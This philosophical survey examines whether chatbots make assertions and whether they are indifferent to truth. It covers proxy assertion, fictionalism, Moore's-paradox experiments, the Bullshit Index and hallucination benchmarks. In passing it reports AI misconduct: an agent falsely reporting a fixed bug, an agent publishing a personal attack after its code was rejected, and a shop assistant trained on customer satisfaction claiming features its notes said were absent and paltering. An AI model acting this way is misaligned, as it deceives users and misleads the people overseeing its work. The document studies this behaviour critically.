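But a dying man who no longer cares about his reputation can still assert that he hid the money in the barn. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that assertion requires only the capacity to be sanctioned, which he has had all his life. If the capacity is enough, though, a speaker needs nothing at stake in the particular assertion, and it is less clear why a speaker with no interests at all could not make the same one.

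Agents that work on long tasks make the case harder. The traveller's conversation ends when she closes the tab, but an agent that works on a company's software for weeks keeps notes, reports what it has done, and depends on permissions that people can withdraw. If it falsely reports that it has fixed a bug, the team can check its next reports more closely or stop it from changing the code. So the team tracks the agent's credibility, and the agent can write the correction into its notes and act on it the same afternoon, without further training.

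Losing the team's trust also makes it harder for the agent to finish its work. Whether that is bad for the agent depends on whether having a goal is enough for having an interest. A heating system that loses power fails to keep the house warm, but we don't feel sorry for it. Unlike a heating system, an agent can foresee a loss of trust and plan to avoid it, which is at least closer to caring about something.

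A model's behaviour can be misleading about whether it asserts what its sentences say. HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026) discusses an AI agent that submitted code to an open-source project in February 2026 and published a personal attack when the code was rejected. A person who did this would probably be defending her reputation, but the agent had presumably learned from a great deal of text by aggrieved people, and could have written the attack without having been harmed.

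Sanctions also need a target that persists. If an operator deletes an agent's notes and restarts it under a new name, the bad reputation stays with the operator. Long tasks therefore strengthen the case that agents meet the first two conditions, but the condition about interests remains disputed.

### Speaking through a machine

Even if the model itself asserts nothing, someone else might assert something through it, which philosophers call proxy assertion. Philip Nickel suggested this in 2013, using the example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The father is responsible for what she says.

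Courts have treated some chatbots in much the same way. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) recounts how Air Canada refused to honour a discount that its chatbot had promised a customer. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the court held the airline as responsible for the chatbot's words as for those on its website. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a German case in which the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a medical practice liable for what its chatbot told consumers.

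The rulings support the proxy account because the judges treated the chatbots' statements like ordinary published text, as something the company had said. Liability alone doesn't show that a company has asserted anything, since a company can also be liable for a broken lift.

Williams and Bayne raise two objections. The first is that a general-purpose chatbot often has no clear principal, meaning a person or organization on whose behalf it speaks. No one at the company that made the traveller's chatbot approved the sentence about Lisbon, and perhaps no one there has ever thought about the city's water. The account works better for Mitchell Green and Jan Michel's case, in which a police department issues traffic fines through an AI system and endorses in advance whatever the system writes.

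The second objection, from Butlin and Viebahn, is that there are two kinds of proxy. Someone who reads out another person's script only passes on that person's assertion. A spokesperson who chooses her own words makes her own assertion about what her principal thinks, and people can blame her for getting it wrong. Treating a chatbot as a script-reader ignores how much it contributes. If it is more like a spokesperson, it must meet the same conditions as any other asserter, so the appeal to proxies does not help.

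A defender could reply that people can be responsible for words they didn't choose, as someone who signs a blank cheque is responsible for the amount. This may well explain the German case. But it would mean that the medical practice, not the chatbot, makes the assertion, and that nobody asserts the sentence about Lisbon.

### Make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that users only make believe that a chatbot tells them things. He relies on Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe, in which a prop is an object that determines what players of a game should imagine. For example, a doll leads children to imagine a baby.

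People can also use a game to learn about the prop. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot, and so learns where Crotone is. In the same way, the traveller imagines a character who tells her about the water. She can learn about Lisbon from this game if the program that produces the character's lines is reliable. When she tells a friend, "The chatbot says the water is safe," her report is literally false, since the chatbot has said nothing, but she still gives her friend useful information.

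Mallory's main argument is that the alternative would be mass delusion. He discusses ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. Its designer, Joseph Weizenbaum, was shocked when his secretary, who had watched him write it, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Weizenbaum called such reactions delusional. Mallory thinks that she was more like a theatregoer who weeps at a character's death, and that she may not have wanted a colleague to watch her type about private matters.

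This is a more charitable reading of the secretary, but there are other possibilities besides delusion and make-believe. The traveller may think that the chatbot has told her something without thinking it is a person or imagining a character. Most people have no settled view about what telling requires, and those who think a machine can do it may be right.

Williams and Bayne object that fictionalism puts chatbots in the same class as pocket calculators. Mallory accepts this and says chatbots are just more convincing props. But a chatbot, unlike a calculator, can defend its answer when someone challenges it, whatever the user imagines.

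Mallory also holds that a chatbot's sentences are literally meaningless, but his account of assertion doesn't need this claim. Even if the conventions of English give the sentence about Lisbon its meaning, the traveller can make believe that somebody is telling her what it says.

### Respect and the minds of listeners

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, uses the word "assertion" for one particular way of passing on knowledge, in which a speaker gives her word to someone as part of a joint inquiry. In simplified form, he argues as follows:

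1. A cooperative speaker has "discursive respect" for her listener. She is disposed to take the listener's aims in the conversation into account and to act accordingly.
2. In a joint inquiry, we owe discursive respect to anyone who has it for us.
3. We don't owe it to language models.
4. So language models don't have it for us, and they are not cooperative speakers.
5. Asserting something requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
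6. So language models assert nothing.

In support of the third step, Almotahari argues that you owe a friend an explanation or an apology if you walk away while she is in the middle of a sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the tab while it is still writing. He grants that chatbots might pass on knowledge in some other way, like reliable clocks or monkeys that signal to one another.

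The second step is the most doubtful. Almotahari makes an exception for conversations with very young children, who need not return an adult's respect because the adult is in charge of the conversation. The traveller might likewise owe a chatbot no such respect because its only role is to help her. He also suggests that we owe discursive respect to those whom disrespect can hurt, such as by making them feel small. But a speaker could reliably try to get things right for a listener without being vulnerable in this way, so the argument needs some reason to think that any speaker who reliably tries to get things right is also vulnerable.

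Almotahari also draws a conclusion about truth from Michael Dummett's comparison between truth and winning at chess. Someone who could sort final positions into wins and losses, but didn't know that players try to win, would not understand what winning is. Similarly, to understand what it is for an English sentence to be true, one must know how to aim at truth when asserting things. If models cannot do this, they don't understand what truth is, and it is doubtful that they know what declarative sentences mean. Even if this is right, a model could produce true sentences without understanding truth, just as a chess program can win without understanding winning.

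Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's view that no system can learn what causes what from statistics alone. For example, old church records from Murcia, Spain, show that rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The economists who studied the records think drought explains the correlation, because it led people to pray and also tended to precede rain. But the correlation alone fits equally well with the prayers having worked.

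Tiehen infers that language models, which learn statistics about text, cannot understand causes. He holds that understanding minds means having a theory of what beliefs, desires and other mental states cause. He also uses an account of assertion, inspired by P. F. Strawson, on which a speaker must intend, as Grice described, to cause a belief in a listener by getting her to recognize that intention. He concludes that a system that cannot understand causes cannot understand beliefs, so it cannot intend to produce one and cannot assert anything.

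The argument is weakest where it applies Pearl's view to language models. Pearl's claim is about bare records of prayers and rainfall, but a model's training text also includes explanations of such records by people who already understood causes. Tiehen could answer that a reader needs some grasp of causation to follow an explanation. The dispute would then be about whether models understand what they read, which Pearl's claim about statistics doesn't settle. Models acting as agents can also intervene for themselves, for example by changing one line of a program to see whether it stops crashing.

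Models do well on many tests of reasoning about minds. In one study that Tiehen cites, GPT-4 correctly answered 93% of questions about deeply nested attitudes, such as "I know that you believe that I want you to imagine...", compared with 82% for people. He thinks models do this by learning how words such as "belief" and "want" go together in text, without representing the mental states themselves.

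Even if Tiehen is right, Strawson's requirement may be too strict. Williams and Bayne point out that children under three probably can't form the complicated intentions it involves, and that adults may not form them in everyday conversation. Tiehen accepts that his argument might fail if asserting is only expressing a belief, since a speaker may be able to do that without any idea of what beliefs are.

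In a 2025 keynote talk, Schlangen argued more directly that assertion requires personhood, so chatbots produce only "loose talk". He also presented the opposite argument, that if assertion requires personhood and language models assert things, then they are persons. Anyone who thinks the chatbot clearly told the traveller something, and clearly isn't a person, has to reject the claim that assertion requires personhood.

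### Assertion by degrees

Williams and Bayne think there is good evidence both for and against the view that chatbots make assertions. Chatbots are informative, defend their answers, and seem to switch between acts such as asking, warning, joking and telling stories. We treat a false sentence as a mistake in a chatbot's answer but not in its short story, which suggests that we take only the answer to present something as fact. The case against rests on doubts about whether chatbots understand their words, have beliefs and intentions, can think about other minds, and are subject to the norms of assertion.

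Williams and Bayne look at how children learn to assert. A toddler whose father asks what she did today may answer, "Zoo!" She seems to be telling him that she went to the zoo. But she may only partly understand the word, she probably can't reason about what he believes, and losing credibility does her no real harm. They compare her to a child who can take a few unsteady steps, and call what she does proto-assertion, which has some of the features of assertion, or has them only to a degree.

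Williams and Bayne also count chatbots as proto-asserters, though with a different mix of features from toddlers. A chatbot may grasp many concepts more firmly than a toddler does. It may also have states that work somewhat like beliefs, such as the truth directions that Marks and Tegmark found, and somewhat like intentions, such as internal states that make a model translate or name capitals. On their account, the self-calibrating thermometer has too few features of assertion to count even as a proto-asserter, because it responds to correction but can't explain its readings or switch to telling a story.

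The comparison with children may be less helpful than it looks. We treat a toddler's words as early assertions partly because she is becoming a full speaker. A chatbot that explains its answers better than most adults, but has no interests, is not obviously at an early stage of development. Green and Michel also doubt that an act can be partly an assertion. A promise, for example, either binds the person who makes it or doesn't. Williams and Bayne could reply that even if each act either is or isn't an assertion, the abilities needed to make one develop gradually.

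Pluralism, the view that "assertion" covers several different acts, could also explain the mixed evidence. Some of the disagreement comes from using one word for all of them. Almotahari reserves "assertion" for giving one's word but accepts that everyday speakers use it for almost any declarative speech. Tiehen suggests that full assertion might require intentions about a listener's mind, while proto-assertion requires only expressing a belief. A pluralist could say that the chatbot presented the safety of Lisbon's tap water as a fact but did not give the traveller its word. That would fit the way many people rely on chatbots' answers without feeling betrayed when one is wrong.

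### Moore's paradox

G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did." The sentence doesn't contradict itself, since a person can go to the cinema and forget it. The usual explanation is that anyone who asserts the first half represents herself as believing it, and the second half denies that she does. The absurdity comes from the act of asserting, so it should disappear when a speaker only reads the words aloud.

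Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, used the paradox to test whether language models take the act into account. They tested 12 models, consisting of 11 with published weights and Claude Haiku 5.5, both with and without written reasoning. For each of 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", they wrote three sentences:

- a Moorean sentence: "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that"
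- a coherent one: "The side gate is closed, but that's okay"
- a contradiction: "The side gate is closed, but it isn't"

The models were told that someone called Robin had sincerely made a coherent statement, a Moorean one or a contradiction, and were asked whether what she said made sense. All the models except Claude Haiku 5.5 with reasoning ranked the statements as people do, with the coherent one first, the Moorean one second and the contradiction last. Rewording the Moorean statement generally did not make it more acceptable to the models, so they had not just memorized a string of words.

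The researchers then changed the speaker's act to reading aloud. A teacher asks each pupil to read the sentence on a worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet says "The side gate is closed", and she says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in how often the models accepted each sentence in this classroom scenario.

| What Robin says | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
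|---|---|---|
| The Moorean sentence, with its first half on the worksheet | +53 | +40 |
| The coherent sentence | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |

The last row is a control. Robin isn't reading "It's my turn" from the worksheet, so the classroom setting should not make that sentence acceptable. The large increase occurs only for the words she reads, so most models evidently distinguish reading a sentence aloud from asserting it.

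Zheng and colleagues next asked whether the models reach these judgements by reasoning about the speaker. In a standard theory of conversation, a listener works out the speaker's situation s from what she says, u, by

> L(s | u) ∝ P(s) · S(u | s)

P(s) is how likely situation s is to begin with, S(u | s) is how likely a speaker in that situation is to say u, and ∝ means "is proportional to". If a speaker would never say u in some situation, a listener who hears u should rule that situation out.

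What a speaker would say depends on the norm she follows. Suppose Robin says, "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that."

| Robin's situation | Is the sentence true? | May she say it if assertion requires evidence? | May she say it if assertion requires belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skywalk is safe; she has evidence and believes it | No | No | No |
| The skywalk is safe; she has no evidence and no opinion | Yes | No | No |
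| The skywalk is safe; she has evidence but still feels that it will give way | Yes | Yes | No |
| The skywalk is unsafe; she reads "The skywalk is safe" from her notes and disbelieves it | No | Yes | Yes |

Zheng and colleagues used these four situations and eight others. They asked each model how likely Robin was to say various sentences in each situation, and separately how likely each situation was, given what she had said. On the first question, where the models acted as speakers, most of them followed the belief norm. In the third situation, they rated Robin as likely to say that the skywalk was not safe, despite her evidence. On the second question, where they acted as listeners, the same models often rated that situation as a likely source of the Moorean sentence, although as speakers they had ruled that sentence out there. With reasoning, they accepted as listeners between 27% and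 58% of the situations they had ruled out as speakers, depending on the model family. Without reasoning, they accepted between 2% and 34%.

The mismatch may come partly from how the researchers sorted the answers. They counted a sentence as one the speaker would not say if its share of the ratings was clearly below a cut-off, which varied between models from 4% to 15%. Suppose Robin would say the Moorean sentence 3% of the time in the third situation and 0.3% of the time in each of the other 11. If all 12 situations are equally likely beforehand and she says the sentence, the formula gives the third situation a probability of about 48%. A listener who reasoned perfectly could therefore look inconsistent by this measure.

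When the models were given only the sentence, they rejected it in 70% of their reasoning texts by citing Moore's paradox or the rule that sincere assertion implies belief. They didn't work out what Robin could assert from her evidence and beliefs in any of the texts. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not a requirement on speakers. They acknowledge that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, and that larger commercial models may behave differently.

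The study shows that models know something about assertion, including that an asserter represents herself as believing what she says. It doesn't settle whether models assert anything themselves, because all the questions were about Robin. People can know the rules of tennis without playing it, and toddlers make assertions long before they could judge a Moorean sentence. The results also leave the main disputes unresolved. Williams and Bayne could count them as evidence of a partial grasp of the norms, Tiehen could say they fit his view that models learn how words for mental states go together, and Butlin and Viebahn could reply that a model that knows a rule still has nothing to lose by breaking it.

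### Truth without assertion

The table of Robin's situations also shows that a sentence's truth is separate from whether someone may assert it. In the second situation, the sentence is true, but Robin can't properly assert it. In the fourth, it is false, but she does nothing wrong by saying it, because she is only reading the first half.

Even if a chatbot asserts nothing, its sentences can still be true or false, just as each half of an "or" sentence can be when the speaker asserts neither. Tiehen denies that models can assert anything, but grants that when a model writes "It is raining", the words have their conventional meaning. Mallory would deny that the Lisbon answer is literally true or false, but because he thinks it has no literal meaning, not because nobody asserted it.

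If the sentence about Lisbon has its ordinary English meaning, a traveller who falls ill from the water can call the sentence false, even if the chatbot did not assert it.

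## Whether a model is indifferent to truth

An estate agent tells a buyer that a street is quiet. If he knows about the nightclub next door and wants to hide it, he is lying. If he has never been there after dark and says it because buyers like to hear it, he is doing what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshitting in a 1986 essay. A liar has to pay attention to the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true, though it may happen to be. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt writes that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise", as the agent does when he seems to be describing the street but is only trying to sell a house.

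### The charge against chatbots

In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT and similar chatbots produce bullshit. They dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a program normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it. In their view, the program does the same thing whether it is right or wrong, which is to write convincing text.

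They call an utterance bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to its truth, and they distinguish two kinds:

- Hard bullshit comes with an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is up to. The estate agent's remark is an example.
- Soft bullshit comes without that intention. Frankfurt discusses Fania Pascal, who was ill and told Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. She didn't know how such a dog feels, but she was hardly trying to deceive him about that.

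Hicks, Humphries and Slater are confident that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit. They argue that it either has no intentions, and so does not intend to convey truths, or has intentions that reflect its design, and its designers built it to write text that resembles what people write. True sentences may be more likely than false ones in such text, so ChatGPT can do better than chance, as a good bullshitter also can.

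They are less sure about hard bullshit. They say that ChatGPT's function is to seem like a normal conversation partner, and that having this function is somewhat like intending to pass for something with beliefs. They also appeal to Dennett's intentional stance, arguing that people will predict the program's behaviour better by supposing it wants to seem like a person than by supposing it wants to convey truths.

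The argument about a program without intentions is too broad, because it also applies to a rock. Hicks, Humphries and Slater reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like speech. But the speaking clock that people used to ring up also produces speech, and nobody would call its announcements bullshit. They depend on the actual time, even though the clock has no intention to convey it. The argument about a program with intentions is based only on the model's training to imitate text, but post-training can also reward answers for being correct.

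### Judging the output

Gunkel and Coghlan replied in 2025 that people should judge a chatbot's output instead of the process behind it. Wyatt's *Output first* gives their reasons. One is that models with further training for correctness seem to track the truth, so calling them wholly indifferent to it is misleading, but they still write some bullshit. Gunkel and Coghlan attribute the bullshit to flaws in the text itself, such as falsity, exaggeration and false profundity. Another reason is that a human bullshitter could care about the truth, but it is doubtful that a model could.

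They also want an account on which only some of a chatbot's output is bullshit. In Wyatt's two examples, ChatGPT was asked for five recent articles on theories of truth and listed ones that don't exist, while Claude was asked for a harsh referee's report on a draft and found real flaws in its arguments. Hicks, Humphries and Slater have to call both replies bullshit. Wyatt proposes that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. By this definition, the list of articles is bullshit but the report isn't.

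Output can also track the truth and still be bullshit. In a case from Florian Cova that Wyatt discusses, a tourist in Nice points at a menu and the waiter translates a dish of sardines in oil as "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence". The name depends on what is in the dish, and an experienced diner could work out the dish from it, but it misleads the tourist about what he will get.

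Wyatt's definition is useful for deciding what to do with a particular answer, but it no longer matches what Frankfurt described. A careful historian might give a student the wrong date because the only surviving record is a forgery. Her answer would count as bullshit because it furthers none of the student's aims, even though she took every care to get it right. But if the estate agent's street happens to be quiet, his remark helps the buyer and does not count. Someone deciding whether to trust the agent's next remark needs to know how he came to make this one. The same is true of chatbots, so it is still worth asking whether a model is indifferent to truth, even if "bullshit" is best kept for its output.

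### Whether there must be something to ignore

Indifference can be an attitude or just a lack of dependence. A juror who doesn't care whether the defendant is guilty understands what guilt is and ignores it. A thermometer is indifferent to the colour of the wallpaper only in the sense that the colour doesn't affect its reading.

If indifference is an attitude, it seems to require some grasp of truth. *Language Without Propositions* therefore denies that a model can be a bullshitter. A bullshitter disregards a norm he understands, and on this view a model has no concept of truth. The attitude also matters for blame. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit* stresses that Frankfurt's project was moral, and it makes little sense to blame something for neglecting a standard it could never follow.

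If indifference to truth only means that a model's output doesn't depend on what is true, a model can be indifferent without any grasp of truth, as a stopped clock is indifferent to the time. But then the charge against chatbots is only that they are unreliable in a particular way, and supporting it requires evidence about what their output depends on.

Models may fall between the juror and the clock. The experiments with probes suggest that a model may contain a marker for the truth of simple statements and still write text without using it. That unused marker would distinguish the model from a stopped clock, whether or not the model has a concept of truth.

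This means the charge can be tested. If a model is indifferent to truth, its internal estimate of whether a statement is true should not affect whether it outputs that statement. It should also answer as readily when it lacks the relevant information as when it has it.

### An index of indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure whether a model's claims depend on its beliefs. For each statement in a set, let p be the model's degree of belief that the statement is true, and let y be 1 if the model claims that it is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. Their Bullshit Index is

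> index = 1 − |r|, where r = √(q(1 − q)) × (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ

Here μ₁ is the average belief in the statements the model calls true, μ₀ is the average belief in those it calls false, σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, q is the share of statements it calls true, and r is the correlation between belief and claim. An index near 0 means claims follow beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means they are almost unrelated.

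The index has some odd properties. Suppose, for example, that a model's degrees of belief in four statements are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Statements the model calls true | r | Index |
|---|---|---|
| The two it believes most | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| The two it believes least | −0.95 | 0.05 |
| All except the one it believes least | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Only the one it believes most | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| The one it believes most and the one it believes least | 0 | 1 |
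| All four | undefined | undefined |

A model that calls true only what it disbelieves gets the same low index as an honest one. Liang and colleagues point this out and use the sign of r to tell the two apart. The lying model's low index also fits Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit, since a liar's claims depend on what he believes is true.

The other results are harder to defend. A rash speaker who affirms everything except what she is nearly sure is false gets the same index as a cautious speaker who affirms only what she is nearly sure is true. A salesman who says yes to every question is plainly indifferent to truth, but he gets no score because his claims never vary.

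### What training for satisfied customers did

Liang and colleagues applied these ideas to a simulated online shop. A customer who can see only the prices asks the assistant for a product with a particular feature, such as a television with an OLED display. The researchers varied the assistant's notes on the cheapest of three products, listing the feature as present, listing it as absent, or leaving it out. Another language model then classified what the assistant told the customer.

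The table gives the percentage of cases in which Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature, before and after training on feedback that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

| What the assistant's notes said | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

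In a similar case with an older model, Llama 2 7B, the notes did not mention what kind of display two of the televisions had. Before training, the assistant told the customer that this information was missing. After training, it wrote that these televisions could deliver "deeper blacks" and "more vibrant colors", which are selling points of OLED displays.

The training also raised the Bullshit Index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues measured the model's belief by the probability of the first token of its answers to multiple-choice questions. They conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than much more confused about it.

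The table is better evidence for this than the index, because the researchers set the facts in the notes themselves and did not have to estimate what the model believed. Token probabilities are a doubtful measure of belief, and any error in them would weaken the correlation and make a model look more indifferent than it is. (Probes might not do better here, since those for factual truth hardly detect when a model gives in to a user.)

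Even after training, the assistant was not wholly indifferent to truth. It claimed the feature 30 percentage points more often when the product had it than when the product lacked it. The difference had been 76 points before training, so its claims now depended much less on the facts.

The result also depends on what the training rewarded. A customer who sees only prices cannot tell a true description from an equally attractive false one, so both earn the same rating. If customers had rated the assistant after unpacking the television, the false description would have lowered its rating. The experiment therefore shows what happens when raters cannot detect falsehoods, but does not show that feedback training has this effect in general.

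Liang and colleagues also report an index of 0.952 for GPT-4o mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, in a separate test where the assistant had to advise people about products with known drawbacks. These figures may be unreliable, because they don't match the reported correlations. Liang and colleagues give a correlation of −0.48 for GPT-4o mini, which by their formula would make the index 0.52. The other pairs disagree in the same way, and all of them would fit if each correlation were ten times smaller, so the error may be a misplaced decimal point.

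The second reason, which would hold even if the indices are right, is that the test included only cases where the truth was unfavourable. An honest assistant would believe in the drawback and disclose it every time, so its beliefs and claims would vary little, and a correlation between them would be hard to detect. An index near 1 in such a test could therefore come from either an honest assistant or an indifferent one.

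The researchers also used a language model to count four kinds of misleading language, though human judges agreed with one another only slightly more than chance about which answers contained them. One of the four, paltering, means misleading someone with literally true statements, as when a financial adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns and leaves out its high risks. After the feedback training, paltering was more common in the shop and did nearly twice as much damage to customers' choices. But paltering is an awkward example of indifference to truth, because a speaker who misleads people without ever saying anything false has to keep track of which statements are true, much as a liar does. If a model palters systematically, its claims depend on the truth, and the problem is which true statements it chooses to make.

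### How often models guess

A model that does not know an answer can say so. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by a firm that compares AI models, measures how often models give a wrong answer instead. The questions concern facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The firm defines a "hallucination rate" as

> rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

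The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. If a model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly, answers 15 wrongly and declines 15, its rate is 50%, although only 15% of its replies are false.

| Model | Effort setting | Rate | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | max | 59% | November 2026 |
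| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% | October 2026 |

The figure for OpenAI's model comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the figure for Anthropic's comes from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Effort settings control how much a model reasons before it answers. Their names differ between companies, and "high" is the top setting for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

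A high rate does not mean that a model knows little. The test also has a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If a is the share of right answers and h is the rate, then

> net score = a − h(1 − a)

Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 has 48. Together with the rates in the table, these scores imply that Opus answered more questions correctly than Carbon (about 65% against 59%) but also more than three times as many wrongly (about 17% against 5%).

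A wrong answer may be a mistake rather than a guess. A person who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will answer wrongly without bluffing, and a model may likewise have learned a falsehood. The rate also misses guesses that are right, because they count as correct answers. To separate guesses from mistakes, researchers would need to know how confident the model was in each answer. Even when a model does guess, it may do so only because most tests give no credit for "I don't know".

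### Whether next-token prediction is to blame

Many people who call chatbots indifferent to truth, including Hicks, Humphries and Slater, attribute this to the way models predict likely words. But all four models in the table write their answers one token at a time, so if token prediction by itself made a model bluff, all four should have bluffed at much the same high rate. Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer to only about one in 25 of the questions it did not get right.

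The four models come from three companies and differ in many ways, so the table does not show what causes the spread. Comparing two models from one company removes some of those differences. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate at max effort fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The newer model held back more often, and OpenAI still trained it to predict tokens. Artificial Analysis changed its set of questions in October, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% is not evidence that the rate rose again.

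Pretraining may still explain why models tend to make things up in the first place, as Kalai and colleagues argue. But the spread shows that this tendency need not persist in the finished product. How much of it remains probably depends on choices companies make later, such as whether they reward a model for answering "I don't know".

A low rate does not show that a model cares about the truth. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, and one that had merely learned to decline questions on obscure subjects might do quite well. Gemini 4 Carbon got 59% of answers right, so it was not refusing everything, but Google may have penalized wrong answers in training. A pupil who stops guessing because the examiner has started to deduct marks for wrong answers has not necessarily become more honest. But her answers now depend more on what she knows, so a teacher can rely on them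 more.
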